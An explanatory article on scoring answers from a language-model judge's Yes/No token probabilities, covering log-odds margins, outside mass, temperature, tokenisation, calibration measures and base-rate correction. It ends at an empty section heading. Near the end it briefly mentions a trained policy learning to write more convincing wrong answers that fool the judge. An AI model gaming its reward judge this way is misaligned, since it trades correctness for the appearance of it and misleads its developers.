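# Verdict-token probabilities as rewards: how a language-model judge's yes/no odds become a score, and how well that score is calibrated

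## What a judge model outputs and what a reward needs

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses another model's answer by generating text. Developers use judges to pick the best of several drafts and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. In a common set-up, the judge receives a question and an answer, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the wording that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to "Yes" and 0.28 to "No" as its next word. It will probably print "Yes", and a program that stores only that word cannot distinguish this answer from one for which "Yes" had a probability of 0.99.

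### From logits to a printed verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\gamma$ is the sampling temperature. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since a constant added to all of them cancels out. In the example, at temperature 1, the logit of "Yes" exceeds that of "No" by ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94.

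The program has to choose a token to print. If it samples at temperature 1, it prints "Yes" in about 72 runs out of 100 and "No" in the other 28. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.87, while a temperature of 2 flattens it and lowers the probability to 0.62. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. The printed verdict is therefore either a single draw from the distribution or its peak. Repeated sampling would recover the 0.72 only slowly, since an estimate from 100 draws still has a standard error of about 0.04. Reading the probability directly takes one pass through the model.

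The example assigns all the probability to "Yes" and "No", but real judges usually assign some to other tokens. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", both measured at the position where the prompt ends and the verdict would begin.

A training program can base the reward on either the judge's sampled verdict or the verdict token's probability. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines both options for a judge that replies with 1 or 0. A hard reward is 1 if the sampled verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise, while a soft reward comes from the probability of the verdict token and can take any value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prefer the probability for ranking answers because it reflects the judge's confidence, which makes a wrong choice less likely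 than using the verdict alone.

### Two kinds of reward model

A reward model is any model that scores answers for selection or training, and a judge is only one way to build it. The older way gives a language model a separate numerical output. As Pan, Liang and Lin describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), developers take a pretrained language model and add a linear layer on top, which maps the model's internal representation of the question and answer to one number. The field calls such models discriminative. Their training data often consist of pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and the usual loss for such pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss, is

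$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_a$ the preferred answer, $y_b$ the rejected one, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. A score of 3.1 from such a model therefore means little until there is another score to compare it with. Developers who have right-or-wrong labels for single answers can train with binary cross-entropy instead, and the sigmoid of the output is then an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

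A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as a text token. Developers can therefore prompt an existing model without training it, or have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict. The resulting score already falls between 0 and 1.

Judges also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once. A pointwise judge scores one answer, as in the Yes/No example. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, typically by printing "A" or "B". The probability of "A" measures how strongly the judge favours the first answer over the second. Pairwise judging is awkward when a program needs the best of many answers, as *GenSelect* (2025) also notes. Sixteen answers take 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament and 120 if every answer is compared with every other. The results may not form a consistent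 ranking, since a judge can pick the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

### What selection needs from a score

In best-of-N selection, a program draws N answers to one question, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function to all of them, leaves the winner unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the result depends on the scores only through their ranks within the prompt. Scores also don't have to be comparable between questions, so it does no harm if a score of 0.4 wins on a hard question and loses on an easy one.

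Ties make selection worse. If a judge prints "Yes" for ten answers out of sixteen, a program that sees only the verdicts has to choose among the ten at random, although the underlying probabilities would usually separate them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) calculates the loss on a scale where 0 is the bottom of the reward model's own ordering and 1 is the top. Without ties, the answer selected from N candidates has an expected rank of N/(N+1), and ties can only lower it.

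Some parts of the order matter far more than others. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the distribution of scores for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that position. For scores without ties, the expected quality of the selected answer is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies on the top 1% of answers. A judge that sorts ordinary answers well can therefore still select badly if it gives its highest scores to answers that are wrong but convincing. Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more answers never lowers expected quality as long as $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, so expected quality can decline with larger N only if $Q$ falls somewhere.

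### What training needs from a score

Policy-gradient methods train a model, which the field calls the policy, on answers that it generates itself. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with a baseline, makes the tokens of above-baseline answers more probable and makes those of below-baseline answers less so. The size and sign of each push come from the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same question:

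$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

With one reward per finished answer, every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$.

Take four answers to which a judge gives soft rewards of 0.72, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.41. The mean is 0.57, the standard deviation is 0.111, and the advantages are +1.35, +0.27, −0.18 and −1.44. Under greedy decoding the same judge would print "Yes" three times and "No" once, for hard rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages then become +0.58 for each of the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. Training now pushes the policy towards the third answer exactly as hard as towards the first, although the soft reward had pushed slightly against it. (These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, as some software does, shrinks every advantage in a group of four by 13%.)

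If the judge prints "Yes" for all four, every hard reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, so implementations guard the denominator; *OR Else* (2026), for instance, sets a small positive minimum for the standard deviation. More generally, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers vary little, and that, for this reason, a reward model that ranks answers more accurately is not always the better teacher.

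Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the signal but adds no information. Soft rewards of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 produce advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, about as large as those of the well-spread group above. If the differences in the third decimal place are noise, they affect training as strongly as real differences would, unless the floor is high enough to shrink the advantages.

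Training also depends on the spacing between rewards, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) require that a better answer get a higher reward and that the gap between two rewards be proportional to the gap in quality. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so shifting or stretching all the rewards equally doesn't change the advantages. A nonlinear transformation can change them, as when squaring the four soft rewards keeps their order but changes the advantages to +1.44, +0.18, −0.28 and −1.35.

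### Calibration and ranking ability

None of this requires calibration, which would mean that an answer scored at 0.72 has a 72% chance of being right. Under the definition that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a judge is calibrated if the share of right answers at every score equals that score. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a success rate, or sets a fixed cut-off such as "accept above 0.9" and expects a known share of errors. Softmax does not guarantee it, because softmax outputs are probabilities of the next token, and whether the probability of "Yes" matches the frequency of right answers has to be measured. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues similarly warn in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (2016) that moving a medical classifier's score into the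 range from 0 to 1 does not turn it into a probability of disease.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ scored answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score and averages the gap between the share of right answers and the mean score in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and its label $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

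$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Ranking ability has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-)$$

In a finite set, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie conventionally counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level.

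Ten invented answers, five wrong and five right, show how far the measures can come apart.

| Answer | Label | Score s | Rescaled score 5s − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 6 | right | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 7 | right | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 8 | right | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 9 | right | 0.96 | 0.80 |
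| 10 | right | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The original score is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, so it ranks all 25 right-wrong pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1. Its calibration is very poor. The mean score is 0.895 although only half the answers are right, and the five answers between 0.8 and 0.9 are all wrong. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE is 0.445. The rescaled score, 5s − 4, rises strictly with s, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the ECE falls to 0.225 and the Brier score falls from 0.354 to 0.056. Any strictly increasing transformation would have kept the ranking, including one that made the calibration worse.

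The reverse case is a score of 0.5 for all ten answers. Its ECE is exactly zero because half of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report AUROC next to ECE for this reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The constant score has a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the original score's 0.354, even though the original ranks the answers perfectly. *EpiCaR* (2026) lists the parts of the Brier score as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant score has none, but the original loses more through miscalibration than it gains through resolution.

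Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the scores are binned. Putting all ten rescaled scores into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.225 to 0.025, because scores that are too high for wrong answers cancel scores that are too low for right ones.

Chen and colleagues describe a model that can be perfectly calibrated at any AUROC from 0.5 to 1. Some medical researchers once believed that there had to be a trade-off between calibration and ranking, an idea the paper traces to a proof that no perfectly calibrated model could exceed an AUROC of 0.83. That proof assumed that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they don't have to be.

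A high AUROC can still mislead for best-of-N, because researchers often compute it over pooled answers to many questions. For example, an easy question might have four right answers scored 0.90 and one wrong answer scored 0.95, while a hard question has one right answer scored 0.20 and four wrong ones scored 0.30. The pooled AUROC is 0.64, better than chance, because scores are higher on the easy question, where most answers are right. But within each question, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, so best-of-five returns a wrong answer both times.

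## Computing one score from two competing words

To get a number from a judge, a program reads the probabilities of the label words, the fixed words that stand for the possible decisions. It reads them at the verdict position, where the prompt ends and the judge's decision would begin, and divides the probability of the favourable word by the sum for both:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

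The result is the verdict score. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of decision models for AI agents, computes it after prompting the model for exactly one token, Yes or No, without spaces, punctuation or explanation.

Suppose the judge produces this distribution:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.52 |
| " yes" (lower case, with a leading space) | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.15 |
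| all other tokens together | 0.07 |

The two-token ratio is 0.52/0.72, or 0.722. The denominator, 0.72, is the combined probability of the two label words. The remaining 0.28 is the outside mass, the probability the judge assigns to all other tokens.

Some of that mass belongs to "Yes" in a different spelling. A vocabulary can contain "Yes", "yes" and " yes" as separate tokens, each with its own logit. A more general formula, which Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use for their baseline, therefore adds up the probabilities over a set of spellings for each label:

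$$s = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{Yes}}} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{Yes}}} P(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{No}}} P(v)}$$

With " yes" in the favourable set, the score becomes 0.58/0.78, or 0.744, and the outside mass falls to 0.22.

### The same score from logits

For two tokens, the score depends only on the difference between their logits. Write $z_Y$ and $z_N$ for the logits of "Yes" and "No", and $Z$ for the softmax denominator, which sums over the whole vocabulary. $Z$ appears in every term and cancels:

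$$s = \frac{e^{z_Y}/Z}{e^{z_Y}/Z + e^{z_N}/Z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_Y - z_N)}} = \sigma(z_Y - z_N)$$

The difference $z_Y - z_N$ also equals $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$, the log-odds margin. In the example, the margin is ln(0.52/0.20), or 0.956, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.722. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* computes the margin and then applies the sigmoid. A margin of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, so thresholding the margin at 0 gives the same yes/no decisions as thresholding the score at 0.5.

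When each label has several spellings, the margin is the log of the ratio between the two labels' summed probabilities, here ln(0.58/0.20), or 1.065. The sigmoid again converts this margin into the score.

The margin is easier to work with than the score when the score is near 0 or 1. Margins of 8 and 10 correspond to scores of 0.99966 and 0.99995, which both become 1.000 in a log file that keeps three decimals.

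### Four scores and the outside mass

Besides the verdict score and the margin, developers also use the raw probability P(Yes) and its logarithm. All four agree on the order of answers when the outside mass is zero. When it is not, the raw probability depends on both the score $s$ and the outside mass $m$:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = s\,(1 - m)$$

Three invented answers show the effect. The first has the probabilities from the worked example, without the extra spelling.

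| Answer | P(Yes) | P(No) | Outside mass | log P(Yes) | Verdict score | Log-odds margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.65 | 0.722 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.964 | −3.65 | 0.722 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.92 | 0.952 | 3.00 |

Raw probability ranks A above C, but the verdict score ranks C above A because the judge assigns "Yes" twenty times the probability of "No" for C and only 2.6 times for A. The raw probability penalises C because the judge is likely to start its reply with some other word, which may have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) restricts the softmax to the valid labels, in its case numerals on a grading scale, to remove probability that the model had placed on punctuation, whitespace and unrelated words.

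Normalising discards the total probability of the two label words. Answer B gets the same score as answer A, even though the judge would begin its reply with a label word in fewer than 4 runs out of 100. In an extreme case, a program that reads the wrong position might find probabilities of 0.000003 for "Yes" and 0.000001 for "No" and still report a plausible-looking score of 0.75.

The outside mass also limits how far off the score could be. Some of it may belong to favourable or unfavourable replies in other words. The true score would be lowest, at the raw probability P(Yes), if all of it were unfavourable, and highest, at 1 − P(No), if all of it were favourable. The range is 0.52 to 0.80 for A and 0.026 to 0.99 for B.

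*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a related test. Unlisted synonyms cannot change which choice wins if the outside mass is smaller than the gap between the two most probable choices. Answer A passes, since 0.28 is less than 0.32. Answers B and C fail, C because its outside mass of 0.58 exceeds the gap of 0.38. The test is conservative because it assumes that all the outside mass could belong to the losing side.

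Outside mass is useful for detecting a format problem, but it is a poor measure of judging skill. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six language models on three multiple-choice datasets and found that models put far more probability on the answer choices once the prompt listed them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the average rose from 0% to 67% even when the prompt left out the question. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. Across prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, the rank correlation between probability on the choices and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for GPT-3 curie, an older model trained only to predict text.

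The log-probability of a single label can still be a sensible choice when the program compares very similar inputs. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses log P(True) to track a robot's progress. A video-language model is shown the first part of a recording and asked whether it is true that the robot completes a given task in it. The reward ranges from minus infinity to 0. To draw a progress curve, *TOPReward* rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the recording becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Log P(True) equals log s + log(1 − m), where s is the share of the two labels' combined probability that goes to "True" and m is the probability outside those labels. If m stays constant throughout a recording, it shifts every value equally, and rescaling removes that shift. If m changes from frame to frame, the change would look like progress or failure. To decide whether whole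 recordings succeeded, *TOPReward* instead uses log-odds margins, one between "True" and "False" and one between "Yes" and "No".

### Competition among spellings and synonyms

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader problem in multiple-choice questions, of which the spelling problem is one case. A language model's probabilities over all possible strings sum to 1, so different wordings of the same idea take probability from each other. In the paper's example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the choices include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may strongly favour a bath but put most of that probability on "bathtub", which is not among the choices, so "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath".

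Yes/No judging reduces this competition but does not remove it. "Correct", "Yeah" and "Right" can take probability from "Yes", and "Incorrect" and "Wrong" can take it from "No". The ratio stays the same if both labels lose the same fraction of their probability to other wordings, but it shifts if the losses are uneven. In the worked example, reading only "Yes" misses about a tenth of the favourable probability and none of the unfavourable. Summing over spellings corrects this, but it doesn't show how to divide the 0.15 on "The" between the labels. The reply might continue "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", so the program would have to follow both continuations.

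Longer lists also create errors. A rule that accepts any token starting with "no" also accepts "Now", the first word of many explanations. Gulati and Wunder counted 765 matching tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " November". In their tests, the choice between this loose rule and exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011, presumably because the judges put very little probability on the extra tokens. The choice could matter more for a judge that tends to open with prose, since it would put more probability on those tokens.

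Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that needs no list of synonyms. They divide the probability of each choice after the full question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" can then score highly if the question makes it much more probable. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. On BoolQ, where the answers are always yes or no, the largest model improved only from 62.5% to 64.0%, and the smallest of the four GPT-3 models fell from 58.5% to 53.5%.

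For a judge with fixed labels, the correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds margin:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{No}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{neutral})}{P(\text{No}\mid \text{neutral})}$$

The neutral text is the same for every answer, so the correction moves the point at which the judge switches from "No" to "Yes" without changing the order of the answers. It can therefore change yes/no decisions but not which answer best-of-N selects.

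### Temperature

Since a temperature $T$ divides every logit, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out, it divides the log-odds margin too:

$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_Y - z_N}{T}\right)$$

In the worked example, the margin of 0.956 becomes 0.478 at T = 2, which gives a two-token ratio of 0.617. At T = 0.5, the margin becomes 1.911 and the ratio 0.871. Changing T never changes the order of answers, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. If T is known, multiplying the scaled margin by T recovers the original margin.

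The raw probability has no such simple rule, because its denominator includes every token. Raising T moves probability towards improbable tokens, and the more of them there are, the further P(Yes) falls. If the remaining 0.07 in the example belongs to a single token, P(Yes) falls from 0.52 to 0.35 at T = 2. If it is split evenly among 70 tokens, P(Yes) falls to 0.18. The two-token ratio is 0.617 in both cases.

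When each verdict's probability is summed over several spellings, the score also depends on whether temperature is applied before or after the sum. At T = 2, scaling each token and then summing gives a score of 0.684, whereas dividing the summed margin of 1.065 by 2 gives 0.630. Scaling first raises the share of the minor spelling " yes", so the favourable side loses less. With this method, changing the temperature can even change which of two answers scores higher. It is safest to read the probabilities at T = 1 and apply any later scaling to the finished margin.

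Decoding filters can distort the score more than temperature does. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold and gives all others a probability of zero. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep only "Yes" in the example, and the ratio would rise to 1. *JET* (2026), a method that scores candidate answers by their token probabilities, avoids both problems by computing the softmax over the full vocabulary without temperature scaling or filtering.

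### Split labels and misplaced verdicts

The formula assumes that each label is one token, which depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. One tokeniser may store "incorrect" as a single token while another splits it into "in" and "correct". The probability of a split label is the product of its parts:

$$P(\text{incorrect}) = P(\text{in}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in})$$

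Suppose the first token is "correct" with probability 0.45 and "in" with probability 0.40, and "correct" follows "in" with probability 0.80. The full label "incorrect" then has a probability of 0.32, and the verdict score is 0.45/0.77, or 0.584. Reading only the first tokens would give 0.45/0.85, or 0.529, because it counts replies such as "in part" as unfavourable verdicts. The full calculation also needs the probability of the second token given the first, which the program gets by feeding the label to the model. Developers can avoid this extra work by picking single-token labels, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose "True" for their robot rewards. The other was that its probability differed more between successful and failed recordings than any other token's did.

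Leading spaces cause a less visible fault. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the natural continuation is often " Yes" with a leading space, and a program that looks up "Yes" without the space reads the wrong logit. In multiple-choice tests, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that tokenising the space together with the answer letter changed which model ranked first.

Verdict-token probabilities are of little use if they are read at the wrong position. Models trained to follow instructions often start with a phrase such as "Sure" or "The answer is" before giving their decision. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with these models' written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the first token was a very poor guide to the written answer. The paper identifies sensitive questions, where a refusal is likely, as a particular risk. Ending the prompt with "The answer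 is:" can move the verdict to the next token, but if the outside mass is high, the judge is still likely to write something else there.

If the judge writes an explanation first, the program has to find the verdict in the finished text and read the probabilities at that position. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, do this for judges that grade answers about images from 1 to 5. Any digit in the explanation, such as the 2 in "Step 2", could be mistaken for the grade. Their program therefore looks for the first grade after "Score:", then for one close to the words "score" or "rating", and if both searches fail, it takes the last suitable digit in the text. It also strips leading spaces and tokeniser markers before matching. A manual check of 100 outputs from each of three judges found no errors.

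### Missing log-probabilities and floors

Developers who run a model themselves can read every logit. Commercial interfaces often return only the most probable tokens at each position, typically 20, with their log-probabilities. If "No" is not among them, the developer knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable token returned.

One solution is to compute the ratio from the labels that remain. The score is then exactly 1 if "No" is missing and exactly 0 if "Yes" is missing, so all answers with the same missing label tie. Gulati and Wunder tried this on stored full distributions and assigned 0.5 when both labels were missing. Keeping only the top 20 tokens changed AUROC by less than 0.0001, and both labels were missing in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. These judges nearly always had the label words at the top of the list. If a judge begins with prose instead of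 a verdict, or a program reads the wrong token position, both labels could often be missing, and a default of 0.5 would make the fault look like indecision.

Another solution is a floor, a small fixed probability for any missing label. Kumar and colleagues use 0.00001, a log-probability of about −11.5, for grades missing from the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Applied to a Yes/No judge, a floor $f$ fixes the highest score that an answer can get when "No" is missing, and the lowest when "Yes" is missing:

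$$s_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+f}, \qquad s_{\min} = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

An answer reaches these limits when the label that is present has a probability of practically 1.

| Log-probability floor | Floor as a probability | Lowest score | Highest score | Limits of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | ±4.6 |
| −9 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.99988 | ±9 |
| −11.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | ±11.5 |
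| −15 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.9999997 | ±15 |

Kumar and colleagues tried the last three floors and found no measurable effect on their results, but fewer than 0.5% of the Gemini outputs had a missing grade. The choice of floor matters more when a program uses the margin directly. Moving the floor from −9 to −15 raises the highest verdict score by about 0.0001 but the largest margin by 6, so an arbitrary constant would determine the size of the most extreme rewards.

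A fixed floor can also reverse the order of answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured the first token of a Gemma model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The most probable token had an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth 0.00000032, about 30 times lower than the floor of 0.00001. If a judge's distribution were equally sharp, with "Yes" first and "No" twentieth, the margin would be 14.9. For another answer, "No" might be even less probable and drop off the list. The floor would then raise its probability to 0.00001 and cut the margin to 11.5, so the answer with stronger support would rank lower. Replacing the fixed floor with the probability of the last listed token prevents this particular error, since a missing label can't be more probable than that token.

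## What training does to the verdict probability

A model with random weights would still assign probabilities to "Yes" and "No", so any link between P(Yes) and the chance that an answer is right has to come from training. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is useful for training judges because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the training data.

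### Why cross-entropy favours true frequencies

Suppose developers fine-tune a judge on labelled answers, with "Yes" as the target token after right answers and "No" after wrong ones. With $s$ for the verdict score and $m$ for the outside mass, the loss on a single answer splits into two terms:

$$-\log P(\text{Yes}) = -\log s - \log(1-m) \quad \text{(right answer)}$$

$$-\log P(\text{No}) = -\log(1-s) - \log(1-m) \quad \text{(wrong answer)}$$

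The term with $m$ shrinks as the judge assigns more probability to the label words. The term with $s$ is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, applied to the log-odds margin. Apart from the format term, training a verdict token is therefore the same classification problem as training a discriminative reward model with binary cross-entropy.

Now take a group of answers that the judge cannot distinguish, so that all of them get the same score, and let $q$ be the share that are right. The average loss, leaving out the format term, and its derivative are

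$$L(s) = -q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s), \qquad L'(s) = \frac{s-q}{s(1-s)}$$

The derivative is zero only at $s = q$. If 70% of the group are right, a score of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.611, while 0.50 gives 0.693, 0.90 gives 0.765 and 0.99 gives 1.389. Unjustified confidence leads to a high loss because the loss on a wrong answer grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

Training on individual "Yes" or "No" labels can still teach the judge a probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this to train models to predict whether they could answer a trivia question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the loss was lowest when the model gave "I know" a probability of 2/3. Their score came from an extra numerical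 output, but the same argument applies to token probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared exact probabilities with sampled completions as targets for training models to sample from mathematical distributions. Across 12 models, both types of target made the outputs follow new distributions more closely.

The argument can extend to models that nobody trained as judges. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction from a certain family would lower its loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence there would reduce the loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that models learn the easily learned corrections of this kind during pretraining on large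 amounts of text.

A pretrained model's P(Yes) estimates how often "Yes" would follow a passage like the prompt. This matches the chance that the answer is correct only to the extent that the people who wrote such passages were right. If a model is instead trained on another model's labels, its probability estimates that model's judgments. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) train models to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 will give their answers, and use "calibration" to mean agreement with GPT-5.4. A model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still reproduce every mistake GPT-5.4 makes.

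### When the argument fails

The loss has its minimum at $q$ only if there is enough data for the judge to learn frequencies instead of individual cases. If the judge can recognise every training answer, each answer forms its own group, and the share of right answers in that group is either 0 or 1. Once every training answer is on the correct side of 0.5, multiplying all the margins by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. More training then pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 without making the judge better on new answers.

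Label smoothing limits this by replacing the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the best score becomes $0.05 + 0.9q$, so the best margin stays within ±2.94. Smoothing also introduces a small bias when data are plentiful. For example, a group with 70% right answers gets a score of 0.68.

For the scores to stay calibrated, the answers being judged also have to resemble those in training. Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on new trivia questions after training on trivia alone. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, its scores were uniformly low and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Training on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming together reduced the Brier score on LAMBADA to 0.108. Ranking sometimes transferred better than calibration.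 On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia already had an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the model trained on all four tasks.

### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often balance a judge's training data so that half the answers are right, as Zhang and colleagues did for their generative verifiers. The policy whose answers the judge will score may be right much less often, but this difference has a simple correction.

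Let $x$ be everything in the judge's input and $\pi$ the share of right answers, the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{right})}{P(x\mid \text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If only the base rate changes, from $\pi_t$ in training to $\pi_u$ in use, the first fraction on the right stays the same. A judge that was calibrated on its training data then needs this correction:

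$$\text{odds in use} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi_u/(1-\pi_u)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

If a judge is trained on balanced data, the odds that an answer is right are 1 in training. If 20% of answers are right in use, those odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 in training. Multiplying by 0.25 gives odds of 2.25 in use, which is a probability of 0.69.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose the balanced data contain 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong answers, and 900 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones score 0.90, which is 18% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. If 10,000 answers in use include 2,000 right and 8,000 wrong, the same percentages give 360 right and 160 wrong answers that score 0.90. The fraction of these that are right is 360/520, which is again 0.69.

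| Score after balanced training | Chance of being right if 5% of answers are right | If 20% are right | If 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

The correction adds a constant to the log-odds margin, here ln 0.25, or −1.39. It doesn't change the winner of best-of-N, but it can change which answers pass a fixed cut-off, since an answer needs a raw score of 0.80 to have an even chance of being right. It can also change GRPO advantages if the reward is the verdict score, but not if it is the margin.

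All this assumes that right and wrong answers each look the same in use as they did in training. This assumption fails if the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers. The base rate of right answers can also differ between questions. If developers balanced the data within every question, the judge never learned that hard questions have fewer right answers, so each question would need its own correction.

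### From document ranking to judging answers

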